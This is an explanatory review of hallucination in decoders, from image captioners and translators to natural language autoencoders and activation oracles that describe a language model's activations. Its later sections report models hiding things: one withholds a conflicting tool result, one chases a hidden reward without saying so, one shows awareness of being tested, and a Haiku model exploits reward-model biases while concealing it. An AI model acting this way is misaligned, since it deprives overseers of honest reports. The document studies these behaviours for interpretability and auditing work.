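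The same team developed a measure called CHAIR to count these errors, which later studies of captioners adopted. According to *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), it has two versions:

CHAIR per object = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions.

Even when a captioner invents few of the objects it mentions, a larger share of its captions can contain an error. Suppose it writes ten captions that each mention three objects, and two of the captions contain one invented object each. Then 2 of the 30 objects (6.7%) are invented, but 2 of the 10 captions (20%) contain an invented object. Of two older captioners, OSCAR invented 7.1% of the objects it mentioned and had invented objects in 13.0% of its captions, while the figures for VinVL were 5.5% and 10.5%.

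CHAIR counts an object as invented only if it is absent from the picture. If a captioner adds a fork because of its language prior and the picture happens to show one, CHAIR counts the fork as correct. It therefore misses lucky guesses, which are most common for objects that usually appear in that kind of scene, and the prior is also most likely to supply those objects.

### When sound and picture disagree

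Some models receive sound and video together, and the two can conflict. If piano music replaces the soundtrack of a video of a barking dog, a model asked to identify the sound may answer "barking" because barking usually accompanies such images.

*Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs* studies conflicts between sound and picture in VideoLLaMA 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activation into word probabilities as though that layer were the last. In every configuration they tested, the model settled on its answer at about layer 25. By switching off attention heads, they also identified 21 involved in resolving the conflict, all in layers 15 to 18.

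On conflicting examples, accuracy dropped by 32.3%, to little better than chance. This happened in all three versions the researchers had trained further and in another model, InternVideo2. They conclude that the model detects the conflict early but later replaces it with the usual pairing. Their evidence fits the experiments on Llama 3, where the prior also seemed to enter at particular depths.

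If they are right, the model has information that it doesn't use. But a model could encode that the sound and the picture disagree without encoding what the sound is, and it would then still have to guess. In most videos the picture is also evidence about the sound, so it might outweigh a faint recording of a piano. Researchers could find out more by training a classifier to name the sound from the activations at layers 15 to 18. If the classifier succeeded on new recordings, the later layers would be failing to use information that the earlier ones contain.

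The "prior" in this study is also broader than a language prior, because it includes what the model has learned about which sounds go with which pictures. Improving the model's language alone wouldn't correct that prior.

### How much a translator draws on the source

A source sentence usually contains most of what its translation needs, so translation models are a good place to look for decoders that neglect a strong input.

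Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much each predicted word depends on the source sentence and how much on the words already written. They used layerwise relevance propagation, which starts with the predicted word's score and works backward through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the inputs in proportion to their contributions and keeps the total constant. Every source word and every earlier word of the translation ends up with a share, and the shares add up to 1.

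In English-to-French translation, the source's share fell as the translation got longer. This isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers suggest that as the translation grows, it becomes clearer which source words to use next, and the next word has to fit with more existing text. The share also dropped sharply for the token that ends the sentence.

They then replaced the beginning of the translation with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source's share fell considerably at every position, even when the unrelated beginning was only one token long. A decoder that has made a mistake is in a similar situation, since its earlier words no longer match the source. This looks like a case of unused information, because the source still contains what the decoder needs. But the example is imperfect, because no continuation can both complete the unrelated French naturally and translate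 the English correctly.

The training method affected how much the model relied on the source. Voita and colleagues compared teacher forcing with minimum risk training, in which the model produces whole translations and learns from their quality. When the translation began with unrelated text, the model trained with minimum risk training gave the source the largest share of any model they tested. Replacing 10% of the translation's earlier words with random ones during training also raised the source's share, while replacing words in the source lowered it. In both cases, the model learned to depend less on the corrupted input.

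A word's source share can be high even when its information gain is low. If a translation model has just written "New", the source adds little information about the next word, "York", because "York" was already likely, but the model may still have used the source to predict it. An earlier method by Ma and colleagues came closer to measuring information gain by comparing the main decoder with a second one that couldn't see the source. Voita and colleagues object that the two decoders can make similar predictions even if the main one uses the source.

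*Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) offers another measure. It adds small random changes to the vectors for the source words and records how much the probability of the next word varies, then does the same for the earlier words of the translation. The two measurements are separate, so they don't have to add up to 1, and a word can be sensitive to both inputs or to neither. None of these methods shows whether the translation is correct, since a model can draw heavily on the source and still mistranslate it.

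The source's share also changed during training, falling at first, then rising, and later changing only a little. The first stage resembles the start of posterior collapse, but a translation model has no KL penalty that pushes information out of its latent, so the decoder can still learn to use the source later.

Translation models trained on more sentence pairs, up to 30 million, generally relied proportionally more on the source. More training data can therefore help a decoder use information already in its input.

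## What do decoders of a language model's activations invent?

Nobody can read an activation to check a description of it, the way a bilingual reader can check a translation against its source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore score a description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to write fluent English descriptions using this score. The descriptions often capture something real about the model, but they also contain a lot of invented detail.

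### How the autoencoder learns

The researchers make two adapted copies of a target model, the model whose activations they want to understand. They run ordinary text through the target model and record activations from one layer, which is about two-thirds of the way through the network in their main experiments on Claude. They then rescale each activation to length 1.

One copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of one token's embedding. It is prompted to describe the activation in four or five snippets of text, and it writes at most about 500 tokens.

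The other copy, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the target model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt and outputs a vector. It never receives the original text or activation, so the description is its only information about either.

Training tries to minimize the squared error:

loss = average of ‖activation − reconstruction‖².

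For one activation, this means subtracting each number in the reconstruction from the matching number in the original, squaring the differences and adding them up. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the result with the error from always guessing the mean activation:

FVE = 1 − (loss ÷ loss from guessing the mean).

If guessing the mean gives a loss of 0.5 and the NLA's loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

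The researchers train the reconstructor on this error by ordinary regression. They use reinforcement learning for the verbalizer because its output is a series of separate words, and a word can't be changed by a tiny amount to see whether the error falls. In their version for open-weight models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. The update then makes descriptions with smaller errors more likely and those with larger errors less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, so it adapts as the verbalizer's writing changes.

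The loss doesn't require readable English. In some early experiments, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up, because the reconstructor could still decode them. To prevent this, the researchers first give both copies some supervised training, called a warm start, and add a KL penalty to the verbalizer's reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the penalty as growing the further the verbalizer's next-token probabilities drift from those it gave after the warm start.

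This penalty discourages changes to the patterns the verbalizer learned during the warm start, whether good or bad. Because the warm-started version also received the activation, the penalty doesn't pull the verbalizer toward its language prior alone. It also differs from the KL penalty in a variational autoencoder, which discourages the latent from carrying information. Here the latent is a fixed activation, and the penalty applies only to the wording of the description.

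After the warm start, the FVE is typically about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6 to 0.8 in the three Claude models, and each doubling of the training steps adds roughly the same amount. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the FVE compares vectors, not claims, so a value of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the claims in a description are true.

### Summaries by a writer who saw the whole text

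The verbalizer starts with a strong language prior because it is a copy of a model that has already learned about Korean kings, children's poems and everything else in its training text. But the copy has never received an activation in place of a word, and it writes nonsense until the warm start trains it to respond to one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 writes a summary of the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

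Claude has read the whole text up to the cut, while the verbalizer receives one vector from the end of it. Claude's instructions make this difference larger. Claude is asked for the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting the next words, invited to include specific examples from the text, and told to "Be specific and precise." The instructions encourage words such as "often" and "typically" only for a model's uncertainty about what comes next, so Claude has no reason to be vague about a date it has just read.

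In one published training example, the text describes the arrest of a group of Korean officials and breaks off after "Jos" in the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". In its summary, Claude dates the arrests to November 15, 1519, quotes two section headings and adds that the title has already appeared twice. The verbalizer must learn to write all of this detail from the activation at "Jos".

That activation needs to help the target model finish the word "Joseon", and it probably also encodes the topic and the formal style. It may or may not encode the day of the arrests or the number of times a title has appeared. If it doesn't encode the day, this example teaches the verbalizer to give an exact date when its latent has none, as the WikiBio biographies can teach a decoder to name a drummer's band.

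The link between this mismatch and the invented details is an inference from research on biographies and news summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. There is also evidence that habits from the warm start last. The style of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs and bold headings, persists through reinforcement learning, and according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a verbalizer that started with implausible statements kept writing them. Researchers could test the inference directly by removing from the summaries every detail that a separate classifier can't recover from the activation, then checking whether the finished verbalizer invents less.

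### Korean annals and a white jacket

To study what NLAs invent, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from each description and compared them with the text. Haiku was generally reliable but sometimes put a claim in the wrong category.

One of the texts was about Korean historical records. The verbalizer wrote that it referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the royal annals of the Joseon dynasty, but the text didn't mention them. The annals are probably the best-known Korean historical records, so once the verbalizer has written that a text about Korean records cites a source, its language prior alone would give their title a high probability.

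Nobody has measured how much of that probability came from the prior, though, and the activation might have contributed. When the target model processes a passage about Korean records, it may associate the passage with the annals or predict that the text will soon mention them. The activation would then contain information about the annals, and the verbalizer's mistake would be to present it as part of the text. Comparing the description with the text shows that the claim is false, but not whether it came from the prior or the activation.

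One description of a poem mixes real and invented content. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the start of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and applied the NLA at the end of the line. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, although the word had not appeared yet. To test whether this reflected a planned rhyme, the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and also changed related words such as "carrot". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activation. When the added difference was large enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", though the change worked only about half the time.

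So the rabbit in the description was connected to what Claude was about to write. But the description also contained the heading "Foolish poetry!", a request for help with rhymes, and the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic uses as its example of a hallucination. None of these were in the prompt. The verbalizer got the silly verse and the hungry animal right, but added the kind of text that might surround such a poem.

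The white jacket is unusual because it has little to do with the poem. Most false claims, such as the one about the Korean annals, are loosely related to the text. Claims about the general theme are more often right than claims about particular details. Quotation marks don't help much in judging whether a sentence is in the text, since the verbalizer sometimes reproduces a sentence exactly and sometimes makes one up.

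An example from Lek and colleagues suggests that a latent can also carry part of a detail. Their source text reads, "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". In one description, the NLA for Qwen2.5 gave the man's real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The description correctly conveyed that the sentence reveals someone's real name. The invented surnames look a bit like "Grizzell", so the activation may have kept some of the spelling. If so, the verbalizer had some evidence about the name but not enough to get it right, and filled in the rest with plausible first names and endings.

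### How often the claims are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, even though the FVE about doubled and the descriptions became more informative. They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't reward invention directly. The verbalizer was therefore already inventing details about as often at the end of the warm start. That is consistent with it learning to do so from Claude's summaries, but a language prior present from the beginning could produce the same result.

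The rate may not stay flat in other models. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller open-weight models, unsupported and contradicted claims made up a larger share of both the claims and the text as the FVE rose, with increases of up to 11 percentage points.

They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. In one test, a separate language model read only an NLA's description and had to pick the true next 32 tokens of the source text from ten candidates. In another, a judge compared the claims in each description with the source text.

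| Target model | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of description in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

A description can therefore identify the right text even when most of its claims are wrong. For example, a description that names the wrong king can still show that the text is about Korean history, which is enough for a reader to pick the right continuation if the other nine are about other subjects. The descriptions carry more than the topic, though, since they also helped the judge answer questions about pairs of very similar texts.

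Several differences between the studies could explain why one found a flat rate and the other a rising one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied larger Claude models and counted claims that were verifiably false. Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text neither confirms nor rules out, used a different judge, and had a different model write the warm-start summaries. Neither group found less invention as reconstruction improved.

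### Questions that suggest an answer

Activation oracles answer a specific question instead of writing an open description. In one example from Anthropic's introduction to the method, researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three out of four tests like this.

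An oracle learns from several kinds of examples. Some are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its tone is positive. In others, the oracle must reproduce the words before or after the activation. A third kind uses conversations in which the target model had special instructions, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle must say how the model tends to behave. The model that wrote the reference answers for this third kind could read the instructions, but the oracle receives only activations.

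This is the same mismatch as in the NLA's warm start, but here a source connects it to invention. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that the answers to such questions are often hard to recover from the activations, and that training on these questions may directly encourage guessing when the activations lack the information.

The question itself makes guessing easier, because a reason is a likely reply to "why", just as a name is likely to follow the word "King". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their verbalizers further to turn them into oracles, then asked them questions such as "Why did the assistant answer with this?" In one case, the assistant was answering a request about bypassing electronic locks. The oracle replied that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because it is "sticky" in their minds, an explanation about memorable brand names that had nothing to do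 with the request.

The researchers find such answers harder to interpret than an NLA's inventions, because the question gives the oracle material for a plausible story. Scores could also move by about 10% in either direction with small changes in wording, such as asking whether the assistant had answered "out of ethical concern" instead of asking the open "why" question. The researchers caution that they used only a simple recipe to train their oracles, which probably made both problems worse.

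Information gain shows why an unprompted description is often better evidence than an answer to a direct question. Suppose a verbalizer would mention Russian in 1 out of 1,000 descriptions if it had no information from the activation. To raise that to 1 in 2, the activation has to contribute about 9 bits. If we instead ask an oracle, "Does the model think the user is Russian?", it might answer "yes" half the time without any information from the activation, so the activation has to contribute 0 bits to reach the same rate.

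During testing at Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a user writing in English. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. In five conversations, each with a different unexpected language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language that Claude later used and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. A verbalizer that was only guessing would have been unlikely to pick the right language each time. The researchers later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

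An oracle's answer also looks the same whether or not the activation supports it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the answer is plain text with no sign of certainty, and quotes the developers' warning that their oracle "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low". The same paper also cites tests on safety questions in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

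Even a correct answer may not tell us much about the target model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle infers roughly what the surrounding text was and answers from that. Any capable language model given that text could produce the same answer.

### Claims about the model's thinking

These error rates all concern claims about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their results don't cover claims about what the model is thinking, and Lek and colleagues exclude both those claims and predictions about later text from their count. Yet people use an NLA mainly to learn what the model is thinking, since they can read the input text themselves.

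A decoder can misreport what the target model has computed even when every fact behind its claim is correct. Anthropic's introduction to oracles describes a target model that has picked up clues about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle with the same clues might draw that conclusion itself and report it as the target model's. Similarly, if an activation records that a text is about Korean officials arrested in 1519, a verbalizer with enough knowledge of history could add that Jungjong was king. This would be true, but the target model may never have computed it.

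Researchers can sometimes check these claims by other means. In one test, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 but rigged a tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which traces the internal features that contributed to an output, supported this account.

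At the token where Claude gave its answer, the descriptions also mentioned deception. Earlier descriptions did not, so the researchers concluded that Claude had registered a discrepancy and was not planning to deceive anyone. That may be right, but the attribution graph only supports the claim about where the answer came from. The verbalizer could have added the deception because stories about hidden tool results often involve it.

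Claims about whether a model suspects it is being tested are even harder to check. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions indicated this suspicion for 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, but for less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, these descriptions tended to become less common. When they pushed Claude's activations toward or away from awareness of being tested, the descriptions changed in the expected direction.

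These experiments show that the descriptions respond to something in the activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that this need not be a belief about being tested. An activation that recorded only artificial wording or the usual format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes, and the verbalizer might add the idea of evaluation, since text about artificial-looking tasks for AI models often discusses it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer given only one activation is less able to make such inferences than a model that reads the whole conversation.

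*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a small test that compared an oracle's claims about a model's confidence with the model's factual errors. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B for details about the film *Her* and found three errors among the 14 details it gave. They then gave an oracle activations from the answer and asked whether the model was confident in each statement. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were among the errors. But asking Qwen follow-up questions about its answer worked about as well, and an error is only indirect evidence of low confidence, because a model can also be confident and wrong.

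## Why does training on reconstruction leave invented details in place?

An NLA's training seems to discourage invented details. The reconstructor receives only the description, so if the verbalizer writes "King Jungjong" for an activation that records only Korean history, the reconstructor should produce a vector that suits a text about Jungjong. That vector should be further from the original activation than one built from "a Korean king", so the verbalizer would get a lower reward for the invented name. Over many examples, it should learn to leave such names out.

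In practice, training on reconstruction has mostly left false claims in place. Their share stayed flat in the Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied and rose in the three smaller models that Lek and colleagues trained.

### Deleting one claim at a time

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor relies more on true claims than on false ones. They deleted one claim at a time from descriptions produced by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one.

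Deleting a false claim that was related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. For example, the invented reference to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" correctly suggests that the text concerns Korea, a royal dynasty and historical records, so deleting it may increase the error by removing those correct hints along with the false claim. A vaguer phrase such as "Korean court records" might keep the hints without the falsehood, but a deletion test doesn't compare the two phrases.

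Both patterns are averages and are noisy in individual texts, so the researchers describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim. They also point out that further training didn't reduce invention, although it might be expected to if true claims matter more. The weak signal may be part of the reason. The verbalizer gets one reward for a whole description, so a small, unreliable penalty for one wrong name is easily lost among the other differences between two descriptions.

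Another of their tests suggests that even contradictory claims can help the reconstructor. When a language model rewrote the descriptions to make them coherent, removing claims that contradicted each other, the FVE dropped substantially. The researchers expected a drop because the rewriting removes information. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so some of the text that helped the reconstructor must have been false.

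An NLA gave three wrong names for Di'Jonn Grizzell. Together, the three names may contain more information about the spelling in the activation than any one of them does. Keeping only one would make the description more coherent but possibly less useful to the reconstructor.

### When a false detail costs nothing

The reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's own descriptions, so it can adapt to the verbalizer's errors. Under a squared-error loss, the best vector it can produce from a description is the average of all the activations that lead to that description. Suppose an activation encodes only Korean history and the verbalizer picks one of our four kings at random. The activations that lead to "King Jungjong" are then the same mixture as those that lead to "King Sejong". Their averages are equal, so the best reconstructor's output doesn't depend on which king is named. "King Jungjong"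 gets the same reward as "a Korean king", and training doesn't push the verbalizer toward the vaguer phrase.

A false name can even improve the reconstruction. Suppose the activations also distinguish texts about court politics from texts about science, and the verbalizer tends to write "Jungjong" for political texts and "Sejong" for scientific ones. If most of the texts mention neither king, most of these claims are false. But the reconstructor can still infer the kind of text from the name, so leaving the name out would increase the error.

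*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures how much a reconstruction depends on a claim by flipping the claim and recording how much the reconstruction quality drops. In one case, the reconstruction depended on a description's wording even though that wording was false.

Training on reconstruction would discourage invented names if the reconstructor treated every name as correct. It may do so early on, because Claude could see the text when it wrote the warm-start summaries, so the names in them are usually right. An invented name then increases the reconstruction error, and training can reduce that error by teaching the verbalizer to stop inventing names or the reconstructor to discount them. Discounting them is probably easier, since the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and only the verbalizer is penalized for drifting away from the warm start.

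Training on squared error can also fail to reward true details. Lek and colleagues show that a more precise description gets no extra reward if it changes the range of activations that fit the description but leaves their average the same. Suppose four activations fit the phrase "Korean history", and their values on one coordinate are −1, 0, 0 and 1. The best guess for that coordinate is 0, with an average squared error of 0.5. If the verbalizer adds a true detail that separates the two zeros from the −1 and the 1, the average of each pair is still 0, so the best guess doesn't change. The squared error is 0 for one pair and 1 for the other, so the average error is still 0.5 and the reward is the same.

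### Carthage and the false warm start

If useless text lowers the reward, training should remove it. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's published training code and 20,000 documents. Their control, an ordinary NLA, reached an FVE of 0.70.

They then trained a second NLA with one change. They added a sentence borrowed from the Roman senator Cato, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", to every summary in the warm start. The verbalizer learned to end every description with it, but the sentence disappeared completely within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the full run.

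The researchers also asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, so that it would be harder to remove. One summary compared the momentum of a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 iterations, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 only 0.6% did.

A sentence that is the same in every description gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation. In these experiments it also used up some of the 150 tokens allowed per description, so the verbalizer could reduce the error by replacing it with something that varied with the activation. The penalty for drifting from the warm start presumably applied here too, but training still removed the Carthage sentence, which limits how far that penalty can explain why false claims survive. Those that do survive are therefore probably either useful to the reconstructor or too short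 for removing them to help much.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to write summaries in which every statement was related to the text but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers warm-started an NLA on these summaries, trained it in the usual way, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge its claims about 1,000 texts not used in training. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text, and partly true claims received partial credit.

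| NLA and stage | FVE | Plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, after warm start | 0.61 | 21% |
| Ordinary summaries, after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries, after warm start | 0.33 | 0.08% |
| False summaries, after reinforcement learning | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the FVE of the NLA with the false start but barely improved its accuracy. Its FVE finished only 0.02 below the control's, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. In the control, the share of plausible claims fell by almost two-thirds while FVE rose.

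One of the researchers' two explanations for how such inaccurate descriptions can work so well is that a few true statements account for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude was told to say only false things, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. A typical description ends with a paragraph about this final token, and earlier work had found that removing that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two has hardly any effect. In a side experiment, the researchers therefore kept only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary summaries. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.67 after only 540 training iterations instead of 780.

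If the last paragraph alone allows nearly as good a reconstruction as the whole description, training does little to make the rest true. The side experiment doesn't quite prove that the last paragraph works this well, because a verbalizer limited to one paragraph may learn to include the topic there too.

The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, as in the example of the political and scientific kings. For a text about strength training that broke off at "exer", partway through "exercise", the NLA with the false start described a book on exercise for rehabilitation programs. The text wasn't a book, but the description had the right subject and final fragment. Both explanations may be correct, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

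The researchers tested one small, rather old model with a fifth of the documents Anthropic used for it, so their results may not carry over to larger models. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE (0.61), but a much larger share of its claims were plausible. The percentages also depend on the judge, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that the experiments don't address whether a language model is a valid judge of plausibility. An error in the judge's standards could change all four percentages, but would be unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between two NLAs that reconstruct almost equally well.

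### Identifying an activation and describing it correctly

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about trademark compliance, and the other conversations in a collection are about recipes, homework and travel. We could match a description to the right conversation even if it had "copyright" in place of "trademark". This matching is called identification. Choosing between "trademark" and "copyright" is called discrimination, and a reader needs it to trust a specific claim.

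*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft by Kevin Denamganaï, measures both on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test uses the NLA's reconstructor as the reader, turning each candidate description into a vector and picking the one closest in direction to the original activation. This should favor the NLA, since the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and its output can be compared with the real activation, a comparison a human reader can't make.

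The identification test compared each of 40 conversations' own description with eight descriptions from other conversations, and the correct one won all 320 comparisons. The discrimination test compared the original description with a version in which another language model had changed a single claim while keeping 96% to 98% of the tokens. One version changed only "trademark" to "copyright". A judge removed altered versions that still meant the same thing, which left 35 conversations. The original description won only 60.2% of the time; guessing would give 50%.

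The standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so the result is about 1.5 standard errors above chance. If the reconstructor couldn't discriminate, a result at least this far from 50% would occur about 13% of the time. Some evidence suggests the small advantage is real. When the researcher swapped words mechanically, without trying to make any claim false, the original won between 48% and 51% of the time. The original won between 56% and 64% of the time whether the researcher altered one, two or four claims.

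One false word has little effect on the reconstruction error, partly because of geometry. The NLA's reconstructions miss the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, but almost exactly sideways, neither toward the activation nor away from it. Someone who stands 22 miles from a town and walks 1.6 miles sideways ends up √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 miles away. The altered descriptions likewise increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for a description of another conversation. Light paraphrases increased it by 1.78 degrees even though they kept every claim intact, so rewording a description raised the error more than making one of its claims false.

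The test could make discrimination look worse than it is because it treats the verbalizer's original description as true. Most of the claims that Lek and colleagues checked from a released NLA for this model were unsupported or contradicted. If the conversation was never about trademarks, changing "trademark" to "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, and we shouldn't expect the original to produce a better reconstruction. A better test would start from claims that a judge had confirmed against the conversation. The experiment also covers only one model and one position in each conversation.

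A private code between the two halves of the NLA probably doesn't explain the result. When an outside model reworded whole descriptions, this worsened reconstruction by a median of only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their bullet points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. These tests rule out a code that depends heavily on exact wording. But a paraphrase keeps any false claims, so if "Jungjong" in practice means "court politics", that convention would survive translation into French.

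### Claims about what an activation does

The experiments so far concern claims about the input text. Šekrst and Geld argue that the gap is wider for claims about the model's thinking. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The quoted words identify the activation, and the claim about softening bad news characterizes what it does.

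If the identifying part is enough for the reconstructor, we could delete the claim about softening bad news and get the same score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector. To find out whether the original claim is true, researchers would have to alter the activation and check whether the model's replies became blunter.

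Šekrst and Geld argue that the deletion results support this. If the reconstruction score measured truth, they say, it would penalize a false claim equally whether or not the claim was related to the text. Instead, related false claims are more useful than unrelated ones, as we would expect if the score measured only closeness. This part of their argument is less convincing, because a related false claim often implies several true ones, so a measure of truth that gave partial credit would produce the same pattern.

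Their general point doesn't depend on it. They accept that changing a word such as "rabbit" to "mouse" can move the reconstruction, so the score can respond to characterizing words too. But the score responds to where the words move the vector, and training never compares the claim with what the activation does inside the model. Nobody has run the deletion test on claims of this kind.

### Differences too small for the reconstruction to register

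Training can reward a correct detail only if the detail noticeably changes the reconstruction. Another group of researchers tested whether details in math problems do this, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 70B. They gave each target model about 900 competition problems and told it to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. They then applied the NLA to the last activation before the answer.

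For Qwen, the NLA reconstructed these activations less accurately than guessing their average every time. The researchers then varied the price of a can in one problem, which asks how many cans of soup a person can buy for a dollar. Among these variants, guessing the average beat all three NLAs.

An NLA can fail this test and still have a high FVE on ordinary text, because FVE depends on how much the activations vary. Suppose activations from ordinary text have a variance of 1 and the NLA's mean squared error is 0.3, for an FVE of 0.7. If the activations for different soup prices have a variance of only 0.05, the same error gives an FVE of 1 − 0.3/0.05 = −5. The NLA's reconstructions can be accurate enough to distinguish a math problem from a poem, but their error is six times the variance between soup prices.

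The original problem was about cans of soup that cost 24 cents each. Gemma's description had candies instead and mentioned a dollar divided by 25 cents, though it included the correct answer, 4. With errors of this size, writing "soup" and "24 cents" would probably have changed the reward very little.

An NLA with a large error can still respond to small differences, just as a scale that always reads five pounds too heavy can still show a one-pound gain. Gemma's NLA responded to changes in the price, Qwen's showed no sign of responding, and Llama's fell in between.

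The researchers also showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten real descriptions and had it invent new ones from the problem statements alone, without access to the activations. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction than the NLA's own, but the best of ten was as good. The comparison slightly favors Sonnet, because choosing the best of ten requires the true activation. Even so, a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description's account of the model's reasoning came from the activation, since a guessed account can score just as well.

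### What does improve with training

NLA training still has clear benefits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested descriptions on five tasks where they could work out in advance what an activation should contain, and the scores of all three Claude NLAs improved as the FVE rose. Some of the gains were small, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task.

These gains can occur even if the share of false claims stays flat or rises. If a description goes from two true claims and six false ones to three true claims and nine false ones, a reader learns more from it, but three-quarters of its claims are still false. The gains may not extend to every use. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Audrey Anurin found that reinforcement learning raised the FVE of open-weight NLAs, while their success at revealing behaviors that researchers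 had planted in a model declined or fluctuated.

Results from independent methods also tend to match the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with features that sparse autoencoders found in the same activations and generally saw strong agreement. But they note that the descriptions are often more specific than the features. For example, a feature for Korean history can confirm that a description has the right topic, but not that it names the right king.

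Steering gives stronger evidence for particular claims. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and used the edit to shift Claude's activation, as they had with the rabbit and the mouse. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. So the word "reward" in the description was connected to something that influenced Claude's choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may have worked like a new instruction penalizing even numbers, which would leave open whether the original activation was a belief about rewards.

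The researchers also tested whether NLAs help find a hidden problem in a model. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about a made-up Oxford study. The study listed supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and Haiku had learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent that could read NLA descriptions found the cause without access to Haiku's training data, and some of the descriptions named the Oxford study.

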